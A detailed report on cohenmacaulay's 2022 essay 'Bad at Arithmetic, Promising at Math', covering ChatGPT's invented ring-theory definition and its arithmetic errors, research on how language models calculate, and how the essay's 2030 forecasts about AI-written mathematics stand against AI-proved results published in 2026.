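# "Bad at Arithmetic, Promising at Math": cohenmacaulay's 2022 essay on language models and mathematics

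## The essay and its experiment with ChatGPT

*Bad at Arithmetic, Promising at Math* is a December 2022 essay about what language models, programs trained to continue text, can do in mathematics. Its author, a mathematician who writes as cohenmacaulay, posted it on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Most of its evidence comes from one long conversation with ChatGPT. ChatGPT produced a definition in ring theory, a branch of algebra, that the author had never seen before, but it made arithmetic mistakes when the author asked for examples. Building on this conversation, the author made three forecasts for 2030 and asked whether an AI mathematician would work on anything humans care about.

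The essay is dated 18 December 2022 on GreaterWrong (2022), a second website that shows the forum's posts, where it has 100 points and 19 comments. The pseudonym comes from Cohen–Macaulay rings, a standard object of study in commutative algebra. The author mentions a background in commutative ring theory in a footnote, asks number theorists for corrections, and claims no expertise in language models. According to a reply in *All of cohenmacaulay's Comments + Replies*, the author used ChatGPT because it was the easiest system for a non-expert to open and try.

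ChatGPT was then less than three weeks old, and OpenAI (2022) offered it as a free research preview. The company had further trained a model from its GPT-3.5 series on conversations that people had written, then adjusted it according to how people ranked alternative replies. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, and that a small change of phrasing could change the answer. Both warnings matter for the experiment. An update in mid-December made the system less likely to refuse a question, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT update for improved factuality and math skills* (2022). The update that OpenAI said would improve its mathematics came on 30 January 2023, six weeks after the essay.

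LessWrong's users review older posts each year and vote on them. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, published in February 2024, gives the figures for posts from 2022. Of 5,330 posts, 579 received preliminary votes, 363 received the two votes needed to be eligible for a written review, and 168 (about 3%) received a review and went to the final vote. The essay came 143rd of the 161 posts with a positive score, and is listed as number 142 because the list starts at 0.

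### The terms, with Z/8 as the example

A ring is a set, such as the integers, with an addition and a multiplication that obey the usual rules. All the rings here are commutative, meaning a × b equals b × a. Z/8 is the ring of remainders on division by 8, and its elements are 0 to 7. In Z/8, 5 + 6 is 3 because 11 leaves the remainder 3, and 3 × 5 is 7 because 15 leaves the remainder 7.

Some elements of Z/8 have a multiplicative inverse, an element that multiplies with them to give 1. For example, 3 × 3 is 9, which leaves remainder 1 on division by 8, so 3 is its own inverse. The same is true of 1, 5 and 7. Even numbers have no inverse, because any multiple of an even number leaves an even remainder on division by 8. The invertible elements 1, 3, 5 and 7 form the multiplicative group of the ring, and the number of elements in that group, here 4, is its order. In Z/m, the ring of remainders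 on division by m, the invertible elements are the remainders that share no prime factor with m.

The characteristic of a ring is the number of 1s one must add together to get 0. It is m for Z/m, so Z/8 has characteristic 8. In the integers, adding 1s never gives 0, so mathematicians define the characteristic to be 0. An ideal is a subset of a ring that one can set to zero to get a smaller ring, called the quotient. The multiples of 8 form an ideal of the integers, written (8), and setting them to zero gives Z/8.

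ChatGPT's invention combines these notions. For a positive integer n, a ring is n-cohesive if p^n divides the order of its multiplicative group for every prime p that divides its characteristic. An ideal is n-cohesive if its quotient ring is n-cohesive. In Z/8, the only prime to check is 2, and the multiplicative group has order 4 = 2^2. So Z/8 is 2-cohesive (and also 1-cohesive), and (8) is a 2-cohesive ideal of the integers.

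### The conversation

cohenmacaulay wanted ChatGPT to produce a definition that was original, logically sound and not completely trivial. Other users had found that an invented setting could change what ChatGPT would do, so cohenmacaulay began by praising its talent for mathematical research. ChatGPT first defined the set of zero-divisors, the elements that give 0 when multiplied by some nonzero element, which students of ring theory learn about early. It also falsely claimed that they form an ideal. An ideal must contain the sums of its elements, but in Z/6, for example, 2 and 3 are zero-divisors because 2 × 3 = 0, while their sum, 5, is not.

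In a few more attempts, ChatGPT again presented textbook material as new ideas, sometimes with errors. One example was the I-adic completion, a standard construction that produces, for example, the p-adic integers from the ordinary integers. This fits the results that Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues (2023) obtained a month later in *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT*. They tested the January 2023 versions on 709 prompts and found ChatGPT most useful as a search engine for known mathematical facts.

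ChatGPT finally produced something new when the author asked for a "fictional" concept. The author found this funny, since in pure mathematics a consistent fictional definition is simply a definition. ChatGPT gave the definition above, under the name "n-smooth", then restated it "in other words" that were not equivalent. The name was also already in use, since number theorists call a number 5-smooth if none of its prime factors is larger than 5. At the author's request, ChatGPT changed the name to "n-cohesive". The author let the bad restatement go because the later examples relied on the original wording.

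A definition is worthless if nothing satisfies it, so cohenmacaulay next asked ChatGPT for an example. ChatGPT offered Z/32 on the first try, which is a good choice, but getting the numbers right took longer.

1. ChatGPT gave the order of the multiplicative group as 32, as if every element of the ring were invertible, and concluded that 2^5 divides it.
2. The author explained the mistake without giving the answer. ChatGPT then listed the 16 odd remainders correctly, but still had 2^5 dividing the order.
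3. The author asked whether it was sure. ChatGPT dropped 2^5 and now gave 2^2 as the highest power of 2 that divides 16.
4. With more help it reached 2^4, which makes Z/32 a 4-cohesive ring.

The author calls such errors "sticky" because the conclusion remains even after the false premise it rested on is gone. Another user's logs from the same week, in *To err is neural*, show similar behaviour on basic arithmetic, with correct statements next to incorrect ones that they contradict.

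I think most readers of the log will conclude that ChatGPT deserves little credit for the final 2^4, since the author knew the answer and kept objecting until it appeared. A question like "are you sure" hints that an answer is wrong if the person asks it only after wrong answers. The list of 16 invertible elements is better evidence, because the author had not supplied it. Frieder and colleagues used a stricter rule and accepted only a correct solution to a single prompt. Under that rule, the Z/32 example fails at the first step. They rated ChatGPT's overall performance well below that of a graduate student, and one of the answers they logged resembles the essay's. Given a true statement about compact sets (in the plane, sets that are closed and bounded), ChatGPT rejected it and offered a filled square as a set that is not compact.

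ChatGPT did worse with ideals. Since Z/32 is 4-cohesive, (32) is by definition a 4-cohesive ideal of the integers, but ChatGPT did not draw that conclusion. Its first attempt at an example used the wrong quotient ring, one with eight invertible elements, and led to a false conclusion. After more prompting, it found the right quotient and withdrew the example.

The author then asked specifically for an ideal of the integers. At one point ChatGPT reminded the author that the concept was fictional, and it gave an example only after the author approved fictional examples. In its example, which involved Z/6, ChatGPT correctly found two invertible elements, 1 and 5, and called the ideal cohesive because 2 divides 2. But the characteristic 6 has two prime factors, and 3 does not divide 2, so Z/6 is not n-cohesive for any n. ChatGPT had also written the ideal as (2,3), the set of all sums of multiples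 of 2 and 3. That set contains 3 − 2 = 1 and hence every integer, so it is not (6). The author took a long time to get this across. ChatGPT kept using fractions to find a single generator, and went back to them even after computing the greatest common divisor.

ChatGPT chose Z/27 as an example built on the prime 3. It constructed the multiplicative group by repeatedly adding 9, but the group actually consists of the 18 remainders that are not multiples of 3. On request, ChatGPT correctly listed the integers that share no factor with 27, but it never identified that list as the group.

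ChatGPT then moved to Z/81, although the author had told it to stay with 27. It listed 27 elements, starting at 1 and adding 3 each time. These are only half of the invertible elements, which also include 2, 5, 8 and so on. ChatGPT gave the size of its 27-element list as 32, stated that 3^5 divides 32, and concluded that Z/81 is 2-cohesive. The conclusion is true, but nothing in ChatGPT's argument supports it. Z/81 has 54 invertible elements, and 54 is 2 × 3^3, so the ring is even 3-cohesive. The author guesses that powers of 2 carried over from the earlier example, since 32 is 2^5 and roughly the length of the list, and that the prime then changed to 3 because the question was about 3. The author adds that this reading is probably too anthropomorphic.

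The best ideal from the session was (8), which ChatGPT wrote as (2,8). But (2,8) equals (2), because 8 is a multiple of 2. The ideal (2) is not n-cohesive for any n, since Z/2 has one invertible element and 2 does not divide 1. The author forgave the slip because ChatGPT's argument is correct for (8). In both this slip and the one with (2,3), ChatGPT behaved as if two integers generate the multiples of their least common multiple, when they actually generate the multiples of their greatest common divisor.

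cohenmacaulay says the Z/32 example took "only mild handholding" but admits that (8) took cherry-picking, forgiveness of errors and heavier guidance. The author did not keep screenshots of the whole later conversation, much of which went in circles, so readers cannot tell how many failures preceded the one success. The commenter gwern objected that ChatGPT did much worse on mathematical questions than related models were known to do, and suggested davinci-003, another OpenAI model. cohenmacaulay replied that ChatGPT was only the easiest system to open, not the point of interest, and looked forward to trying davinci-003. gwern answered that this ease was the problem, because people try the first thing that comes to mind on ChatGPT and declare the technology broken when it fails. Given this objection, ChatGPT's errors may understate what models of the time could do. The objection does not affect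 the definition, which ChatGPT wrote in one reply after several failed requests, with the author supplying only the word "fictional" and the demand for novelty.

### Testing the definition over the integers

The essay leaves open the research question of which ideals of the integers are n-cohesive. The derivation below is original to this report.

Take a positive integer m and write a_p for the exponent of the prime p in it, so that for m = 8 the only exponent is a_2 = 3. Euler's formula gives the number of invertible elements of Z/m:

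φ(m) = the product, over all primes p dividing m, of p^(a_p − 1) × (p − 1).

For m = 8 this is 2^2 × 1 = 4, as before. Now fix one prime p that divides m and count how many times it divides φ(m). Its own power contributes a_p − 1. The powers of the other primes contribute nothing. But each prime q dividing m also brings a factor q − 1, and p may divide that. Write v_p(q − 1) for the exponent of p in q − 1. The characteristic of Z/m is m, so the primes to check are exactly the primes that divide m. Therefore (m) is n-cohesive exactly when, for every prime p dividing m,

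a_p − 1 + (the sum of v_p(q − 1) over all primes q dividing m) ≥ n.

| m | Invertible elements of Z/m | Left-hand side for each prime | Largest n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 = 2^5 | 16 | 4 for p = 2 | 4 |
| 8 = 2^3 | 4 | 2 for p = 2 | 2 |
| 6 = 2 × 3 | 2 | 1 for p = 2, 0 for p = 3 | none |
| 27 = 3^3 | 18 | 2 for p = 3 | 2 |
| 81 = 3^4 | 54 | 3 for p = 3 | 3 |
| 147 = 3 × 7^2 | 84 | 1 for p = 3, 1 for p = 7 | 1 |

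In the last row, the prime 3 occurs only once in 147, so its own power contributes nothing, but 7 − 1 = 6 supplies a factor of 3. In ChatGPT's failed example Z/6, the factor 2 likewise comes from a different prime, since 3 − 1 = 2. This cannot happen in Z/32, Z/8 or Z/81, which each involve a single prime.

The ideal (1) is n-cohesive for every n because its quotient has a single element and characteristic 1, which no prime divides, so there is nothing to check. ChatGPT's claim about (2,3) was also true, since that ideal equals (1), but again not for any reason ChatGPT gave. The ideal (0) is never n-cohesive, because every prime divides the characteristic 0 and the integers have only two invertible elements, 1 and −1.

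cohenmacaulay wrote that classifying the 5-cohesive ideals of the integers seemed "not completely trivial". With the formula it is a short exercise. Let P be the largest prime dividing m. Then P cannot divide q − 1 for any prime q dividing m, since q − 1 is smaller than P. So P gets no help from the other primes, and a 5-cohesive m must contain at least the sixth power of its largest prime. Smaller primes can make do with less. The smallest case after m = 1 is 64 = 2^6. Another is 23,328 = 2^5 × 3^6, where 2 occurs only five times but picks up the missing factor from 3 − 1. Any m in which every prime occurs at least six times qualifies automatically.

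In a later comment, the author noticed the link to Euler's function and expected trouble from the prime factors of numbers of the form q − 1, which are hard to control in general. This causes little trouble when testing a given m, because once m is factored, one only needs to divide each q − 1 by primes already on the list. Counting the 5-cohesive m below some bound would be harder, because the count depends on how often primes q leave remainder 1 when divided by powers of smaller primes. The author's remark is correct if "classify" means counting them in this way.

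The author expected the same problem to be much harder in other number rings, such as the Gaussian integers (the numbers a + bi with a and b whole), and thought a strong result there might be publishable in a mid-tier journal. That seems too hopeful, at least for the basic test. In the full ring of integers of any number field, including the Gaussian integers, every nonzero ideal is a product of powers of prime ideals. If the quotient by a prime ideal has N elements, the ideal's a-th power contributes a factor N^(a − 1) × (N − 1) to the count of invertible elements, and the argument above works with small changes. The answers can differ from those for the integers. For example, the quotient of the Gaussian integers by (2) has four elements, 0, 1, i and 1 + i, of which 1 and i are invertible, so (2) is 1-cohesive there, though it is not in the integers.

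The definition also has a small gap. The author calls it rigorous, and it is for finite rings, but if a ring has infinitely many invertible elements, "p^n divides the order" has no clear meaning without a further convention. Neither ChatGPT nor the author supplied one, and none of the examples needed it.

Novelty is harder to test than correctness. The author judged it from personal knowledge of the literature and described no systematic search. In the comments, cohenmacaulay conceded that one can hardly prove that nobody has studied a concept, but gave reasons for doubting that anyone had studied this one. The word "cohesive" was new because the author had asked for a new word, and the existing uses of "smooth" are unrelated. Ring theorists also seldom consider characteristics that are not prime, and the author found it odd to require the same power n for different primes. These impressions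 deserve some weight because they come from a specialist in ring theory. Over the integers, however, the definition only requires φ(m) to be a multiple of the n-th power of the product of the primes dividing m. This condition belongs to elementary number theory, where the author claims no special knowledge and an earlier version of the idea could easily exist under another name.

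## Why a model might discuss mathematics well and calculate badly

cohenmacaulay's explanation starts from formalism, the view that mathematics is ultimately a game with strings of symbols. The essay's example is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC consists of some starting strings (the axioms), templates that generate more of them, and rules for turning strings into other strings. A theorem is any string that the rules can reach, and a computer can check each move without any notion of what the symbols mean.

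Very few mathematicians reason in purely formal symbols. "Let R be a ring" stands for a long list of conditions, and nobody could keep that list in mind as raw symbols while reasoning about several rings at once. Mathematicians write and think in natural language, and understand how its words correspond to the formal ones. The author suspects that mathematics would not get done otherwise.

The author speculates that a ring theorist thinks about a ring much as other people think about a tree, through a cloud of properties joined by links of different strengths. The links also have a direction, as two kinds of ring, domains and fields, illustrate. In a domain, two nonzero elements never multiply to 0. In a field, every nonzero element has a multiplicative inverse. Every field is a domain, because if a × b = 0 and a is not 0, multiplying by the inverse of a gives b = 0. But the integers are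 a domain and not a field, because 2 has no inverse there.

In ZFC, an implication either holds or fails. The author suggests that in a student's mind, the link from "domain" to "field" might start at 0.7, because textbooks introduce the two together, and fall to 0.1 or lower with experience. The link from "field" to "domain" should quickly get very close to 1, with the small remainder being the chance that the student has made a basic error.

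Mathematicians can unpack a term into simpler ones, and keep going until they reach ZFC. They rarely go that far, since they can call a step obvious and move on. The writing used to train a language model therefore contains mostly high-level terms. The author concludes that such a model could learn the links between these terms without learning the definitions beneath them. It could then make largely true, and occasionally interesting, statements without anything people would recognise as reasoning.

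### A plausible sentence that is false

In the essay's example, such a model would produce the sentence "An excellent Cohen-Macaulay domain is normal", which sounds right to a ring theorist but is false. "Excellent" and "Cohen-Macaulay" both exclude certain kinds of bad behaviour. A domain is normal if it contains every fraction of its elements that solves an equation of the form X^d + (lower terms) = 0 with coefficients in the domain.

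A counterexample is k[t^2, t^3], the ring of polynomials in t, with coefficients in a field k, that have no t term. For example, it contains 1 + t^2 but not 1 + t. It is a domain, since nonzero polynomials never multiply to 0, and standard theorems show that it is excellent and Cohen–Macaulay. But it is not normal, because t is not in the ring even though it equals the fraction t^3/t^2 and solves X^2 − t^2 = 0, whose coefficients are in the ring. The ring corresponds to the curve y^2 = x^3, which has a sharp point at the origin.

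The sentence sounds plausible because every Cohen–Macaulay ring satisfies one of the two conditions in Serre's criterion, a standard test for normality, but the sharp point violates the other. Someone who knows only that the terms are related will miss this violation.

The argument shows at most that a model could talk well without reasoning. It rests on one mathematician's introspection and does not explain why a model would be bad at arithmetic in particular. One likely reason is that arithmetic requires exact answers. A link that holds nine times out of ten is useful for suggesting ideas, but the only correct answer to 416 × 31 is 12,896.

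### What the puzzles were meant to test

cohenmacaulay saw arithmetic as a way to look beneath the style of a text. In one puzzle already in circulation, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. ChatGPT often priced the ball at $0.10, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10, so the right answer is $0.05. cohenmacaulay also invented a puzzle that ChatGPT could not have seen. Jane buys 17 apples and sells 5 to Johnny, who eats 3 and gives the rest back. She loses half of "that quantity" on the way home. cohenmacaulay argued that a language model that solved many new problems of this kind might have some crude internal model of the situation.

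ChatGPT answered 1, but the puzzle is ambiguous. Jane has 12 apples after the sale and 14 once Johnny returns 2. If "that quantity" means the 2 returned apples, she loses 1 and has 13 left. If it means everything she is carrying, she has 7 left. ChatGPT's answer is wrong either way, although 1 is the number she loses on the first reading. One ambiguous puzzle is weak evidence, but the general observation was sound for its time. According to *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence*, no AI could reliably solve elementary word problems as late as May 2023.

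Leading models now score above 95% on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, according to Ni's *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026). Ni warns that some of this success may come from memorised solution templates, which can fail when someone rewords a problem.

*Bad at Arithmetic, Promising at Math* makes the modest claim that ChatGPT approaches a very rudimentary form of research "as long as it has a human guide". The model's promise lay in suggesting ideas. The author expected the arithmetic errors to disappear fairly soon and thought that subtler errors of reasoning would then become visible.

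### The objection that the fault was in logic

The commenter gjm objected to cohenmacaulay that "bad at arithmetic" was too kind. The evidence was ChatGPT's answer to a request for two different groups of order 5. A group is a set with one reversible operation, and its order is the number of elements it has. All groups of order 5 have the same structure up to a relabelling of their elements, so no two different ones exist. ChatGPT offered the cyclic group of order 5 and a dihedral group that it said had order 10, and explained that the two differ because their orders differ.

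About four times, ChatGPT apologised after a correction and then made the same kind of mistake with another group. When asked whether an example existed at all, it repeatedly answered that one did. Its own answer gave the correct order, 10, but it did not apply this to the question, so the mistake was not one of calculation.

cohenmacaulay largely agreed and described the pattern this way. ChatGPT produces an argument that P, Q and R imply S. After the user shows that P is false, it produces an argument that not-P, Q and R imply S. If the user objects again, its next argument uses only Q and R, which are not nearly enough to imply S. The author did not expect such models to become good theorem-provers or logicians "without significant changes".

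The author explained that "promising" meant a larger model of the same basic design, perhaps with more mathematics in its training data, could be of some help to a mathematician. A mathematician might ask it where a certain kind of ring turns up in combinatorics and get back a few good leads along with some nonsense and some invented references. This narrower claim survives the objection because a person can check the leads, but the title sounds more generous than the author's position.

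### Joining language models to proof checkers

cohenmacaulay did not see how to get formal reasoning out of a natural-language model. If every output had to be a valid formal step, the model could no longer make the leaps that discussing high-level ideas requires. gjm replied with a way to divide the work:

1. A language model suggests the next step of a proof, and is often wrong.
2. Another language model translates the suggestion into formal language.
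3. Lean, a program in which a computer checks every step of a proof, or something similar, tests whether the step follows easily from what is already proved.
4. If necessary, a conventional search program decides which suggestions to try.

In this design, a false but plausible sentence does little harm because the checker rejects it. The translation is the weak point, since Lean can only check the formal statement it is given, which may not be the one the mathematician meant. gjm worried instead that the language model would have no access to what happened in the proving part.

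gwern pointed out that people were already combining the two. GPT-f, a language model that proposed steps for formal proofs, had benefited from training on ordinary mathematical text. cohenmacaulay had not heard of it, but had seen demonstrations with Lean. In one of them the system proved a theorem in one dimension and struggled in two, though to a human reader the proofs look almost the same. The demonstrators argued that the two-dimensional case really does contain more steps, which people skip. The author wanted a system that could also skip them, at the risk of being wrong, to get out of a tedious side argument and see where the proof might go next.

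### Whether ChatGPT was a fair test

gwern also argued that sampling a model's answers can show that it has some knowledge, but not that it lacks it. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word, or a few digits), and the program that runs it picks one. ChatGPT's users could not control how random this choice was. gwern suggested taking the best of 20 answers to see what a model could do.

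*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) shows how large the effect can be. It trained models on long multiplications, only a fraction of which, such as 10% or 25%, included the intermediate steps. Accuracy stayed near 0% when the program always picked the most likely token, but in some runs it jumped to roughly the fraction of examples with steps when the program picked at random according to the model's probabilities. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, then raised accuracy when picking the most likely token to 100%. Anyone who had tested only the most likely answer before then would have concluded that these models could not multiply.

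This supports gwern's point about failures. Still, someone deciding whether to trust ChatGPT's answers has good reason to care about the typical answer rather than the best of 20.

### How language models add

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked inside three mid-sized language models and found that they represent numbers as points on a helix, a kind of spiral. To add two numbers, a and b, the models combine their positions to reach the position of a + b, somewhat like turning the hands of a clock. The researchers altered the models' internal values to confirm that this structure affects the answers. *Language model mysteries revealed* summarises a related study by Anthropic, which found that its model Claude does mental arithmetic along several parallel paths.

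These models do have a method, though not the one taught at school. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows where it fails on longer sums. The study gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so for each digit it needs the carry from columns it has not yet written.

In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds column adds up to 5. The 14 tens and 11 units to its right make 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 hundreds. The carry is the whole part of this number, 1, so the hundreds digit is 6. Wen and colleagues found that the model's internal values follow the continuous quantity, here 1.51, and in effect round it down. If the quantity is 1.98, a small disturbance can push the model's value past 2, making the digit one too high. Errors were common when the quantity was close to a whole number and rare when it was near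 the middle. A simple model with random noise of about 0.05 explained 80% of the variation in the rate of these off-by-one errors.

The team also trained small classifiers to read the network's last layer. At one digit position, on balanced test sets, these recovered the correct digit about 95% of the time and the last digit of the column sum almost 99% of the time. Correcting the output with such readings raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a separate test of a simpler version of the method, supplying the true carry gave 96.0%, compared with 90.5% for the true column sum, so the carry was the main weakness. The network contained much of the information needed for the right answer even when its output was wrong, which supports gwern's warning about judging from outputs.

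This explains only some kinds of error. ChatGPT's errors with n-cohesive rings, such as giving the size of a 27-element list as 32, do not look like missed carries. Wen and colleagues studied mainly addition, in a model that reads numbers one digit at a time, so their account may not apply to models that read several digits together.

### Why long multiplication is harder to learn

Multiplication needs more information for each digit. In the product of two four-digit numbers, a digit near the middle depends on up to four products of single digits, plus a carry that depends on all the products to the right. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) from scratch on 80,800 such problems. They trained some models on only the problem and the answer. For others, they initially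 included the written steps, such as 12 × 34 = 48 + 360 = 408, then gradually removed them until only the answer remained.

| Model | Training | Correct products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 layers | Problem and answer only | about 1% or less |
| 12 layers | Problem and answer only | about 1% or less |
| 2 layers | Written steps, gradually removed | 100% |
| 2 layers | Answer plus an extra signal for the running sum | 99% |

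The models in the first two rows got about 80% of individual digits right. They learned the digits at both ends but got stuck on the middle ones, because training never led them to combine the products those digits need. The extra signal in the last row rewards the network for tracking the sum that determines each digit and its carry. The small network was evidently capable of multiplying but needed training that led it to the method. Scale also matters. Bai and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model with two billion parameters (adjustable numbers) reached 95%.

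*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to how the digits are laid out. With a suitable layout, 321 parameters are enough to encode a multiplication rule that works for numbers of any length. The two papers disagree about the cause of the difficulty, but in both, a small network can multiply.

### Calculating with and without written steps

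Most current models get around the problem by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why this helps. Suppose a model has learned only single-digit products, multiplication by 10, and addition, and has never seen 4 × 23. If it can write steps, it can compute 4 × 2 = 8, multiply by 10 to get 80, compute 4 × 3 = 12, and add 80 + 12 = 92. Without steps, it may have to learn to multiply one-digit numbers by two-digit numbers as a separate skill.

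Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight leading models on nine kinds of task, from comparing numbers to computing standard deviations. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits, and the models were told not to use calculators. The models did very well on addition and averages, whether or not they reasoned at length first. Without written reasoning, they did very poorly on multiplication, division, exponentiation and standard deviations, and none scored above 60% on a measure of roughly what share of the digits is right before the first error. Results on these harder tasks improved only when the models could reason at length, and good results took between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. The researchers could not rule out that the commercial models secretly used tools, so they treat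 the scores as upper bounds.

Ni is more pessimistic, holding that leading models still routinely fail even at comparing two numbers, for example by ranking 9.11 above 9.9. Kreitner and colleagues tested comparison directly and found that almost all models were perfect at finding the largest or smallest number, sorting, and choosing the right interval. Their measurements are more convincing than a well-known example. Ni's distinction between representing a number's value and carrying out a procedure on it is still useful, because models with and without long reasoning differ on the harder calculations but hardly at all on comparisons.

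OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to write out its reasoning, struggled to multiply numbers of more than nine digits, according to Yuntian Deng in the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024). A program does not have this limit. In February 2026, the blog Computational Complexity described an easy problem on which the free version of ChatGPT missed some of the solutions. A paid version found all seven by writing a short program that tried every possibility. In practice, whether a model is bad at arithmetic depends largely on whether it is allowed to write out its steps or run code.

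The rest of the essay's description still fits models that answer without long reasoning. In *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, Vatter asked one such model, GPT-5 Instant, about primes of the form x^2 + 3y^2. It outlined a correct argument from algebraic number theory, a subject that takes years of coursework. But it repeatedly failed to prove that any n + 1 of the numbers from 1 to 2n + 1 include two with no common factor. Vatter reports that it almost always paired up neighbours, {1,2}, {3,4} and so on, with 2n + 1 left over. That makes n + 1 groups, so the n + 1 chosen numbers could all come from different groups. Putting 1, 2 and 3 together and pairing the rest from 4 onwards leaves only n groups, so two of the chosen numbers must share a group and the proof works.

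This is an error of logic in the middle of familiar-looking text, and a harder calculation would not have exposed it. The argument from two languages predicts this kind of error, and the objection in the comments was also about it. Such errors occur in research conversations too. The set theorist Karagila describes ChatGPT rejecting a step in an argument and repeating its objection each time he cited a relevant definition or theorem, until he ran out of tokens. But stronger models can also produce substantial proofs. Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* (2026) reports that Tim Gowers compared a result ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found in under two hours to a reasonable chapter of a PhD thesis in combinatorics.

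## The three forecasts for 2030 and where they stand

In *Bad at Arithmetic, Promising at Math*, cohenmacaulay based three forecasts on the ChatGPT session. Each describes something that "a pure mathematics journal of reasonable quality" will have published by 2030. The essay does not define reasonable quality. "By 2030" could mean the start or the end of that year, so as of December 2026, three or four years remain.

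Each forecast depends on who picks the topic, who writes the proofs, and whether a journal publishes the result.

| Forecast | Topic | Proofs | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-chosen topic | An AI picks it and suggests at least some examples and theorems, perhaps with people discarding most of its ideas | People write most of them, perhaps with some closely guided help from an AI | 95% |
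| AI-written proof | Anyone picks it | An AI writes most of a correct proof, and people make at most minor edits and corrections | 30% |
| Wholly AI-written paper | An AI picks it | An AI writes the whole paper, which is correct and original | under 1% |

The author expected the chance of an AI-written proof to rise a lot by 2040. They had no good sense of when a paper written wholly by AI would appear, but thought mathematics would change very seriously once one did.

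A wholly AI-written paper with a proof in it would also fulfil the 30% forecast, but not the 95% forecast, which requires people to write most of the proofs. The 95% forecast could therefore fail either because models never suggest a topic worth publishing or because they become so good at proofs that nobody who takes a topic from an AI writes the proofs by hand.

The author also expected, more informally, that a larger model could offer mathematicians useful leads. This expectation had no date or probability, but the standard was finding related concepts better than Google Scholar does. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The solution needed tools from a distant field, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Finding that connection is a harder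 test of the same ability than the comparison with Google Scholar that the author had in mind.

### AI-written proofs in journals

The best candidate for the 30% forecast comes from commutative algebra, the author's own field. A numerical semigroup is the set of totals one can make from a few fixed whole numbers, using each as often as one likes. The numbers 2 and 3 generate every nonnegative whole number except 1, which is called a gap. The corresponding ring is k[t^2, t^3], the counterexample from the previous section. Its two generators satisfy one basic relation, (t^2)^3 = (t^3)^2, which has degree 6. With more generators there can be many relations, then relations among those relations, and so on. Fel conjectured a formula that uses the gaps and the generators to compute certain sums of powers of the degrees of all these relations.

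*Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) proves the formula. AxiomProver, a system from the start-up Axiom Math, produced the proof automatically from a statement of the conjecture in ordinary language, and Lean has checked all of it. The preprint dates from February 2026, and by late June the paper had been assigned to volume 224 of the *Journal of Combinatorial Theory, Series A*, a respected journal.

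Whether this fulfils the forecast depends on what counts as the proof. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), Axiom's system, AxiomProver, translates a problem into Lean and proves it, a separate program checks every step, and mathematicians then write an article explaining the result. The forecast has come true if "proof" means the Lean proof, which an AI wrote, but not if it means the journal article, which people wrote. The forecast's wording favours the stricter reading, because "editing and corrections" are things people do to a draft. But cohenmacaulay's doubt was about AI's ability to prove theorems, and a journal has now published a theorem that an AI proved.

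Mathematics journals have dealt with papers in two parts before. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), when the *Annals of Mathematics* considered Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal balls, it adopted a policy of printing "the human part of the paper" and keeping the code and its output on the journal's website. A judge who treats both parts as published would have good reason to call the 30% forecast met.

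In May 2026 Axiom told Axios that five journals had accepted its papers, but the division of work between people and AI varies from paper to paper, so we can't tell from the number of accepted papers how many proofs an AI found. For *Parity of k-differentials in genus zero and one* (2026), AxiomProver found the key reformulation and the proof strategy, and people then wrote the paper without AI. For *Chebyshev quotients, Demazure multiplicities, and Dyck-path models* (2026), people supplied the main theorems and AxiomProver formally proved them. For several of the newer results on its website, Axiom credits its mathematicians with the proof and AxiomProver with formalising it.

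In other cases an AI had a larger part in the readable text, but no journal was involved. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) concerns a question about factorials that Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, settled in January 2026 with a proof in Lean. The mathematician who wrote the paper worked with ChatGPT to turn the proof into a readable version, and checked everything by hand as carefully as for a journal submission. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) noted in August that the AI solutions of Erdős problems it discusses had not yet appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

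The disproof of the unit distance conjecture has won high praise without journal publication. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, it would merit publication in a top journal even if people had found it unaided. The Decoder reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers would have accepted it for the *Annals* "without any hesitation". These expert opinions about its quality don't satisfy the forecast, which requires publication.

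### The 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the 372 were roughly 9% of the total. The Xena Project, a blog about formal proof, reported that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

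Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, repeats OpenAI's warning that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and that some of the results without formal proofs could have issues.

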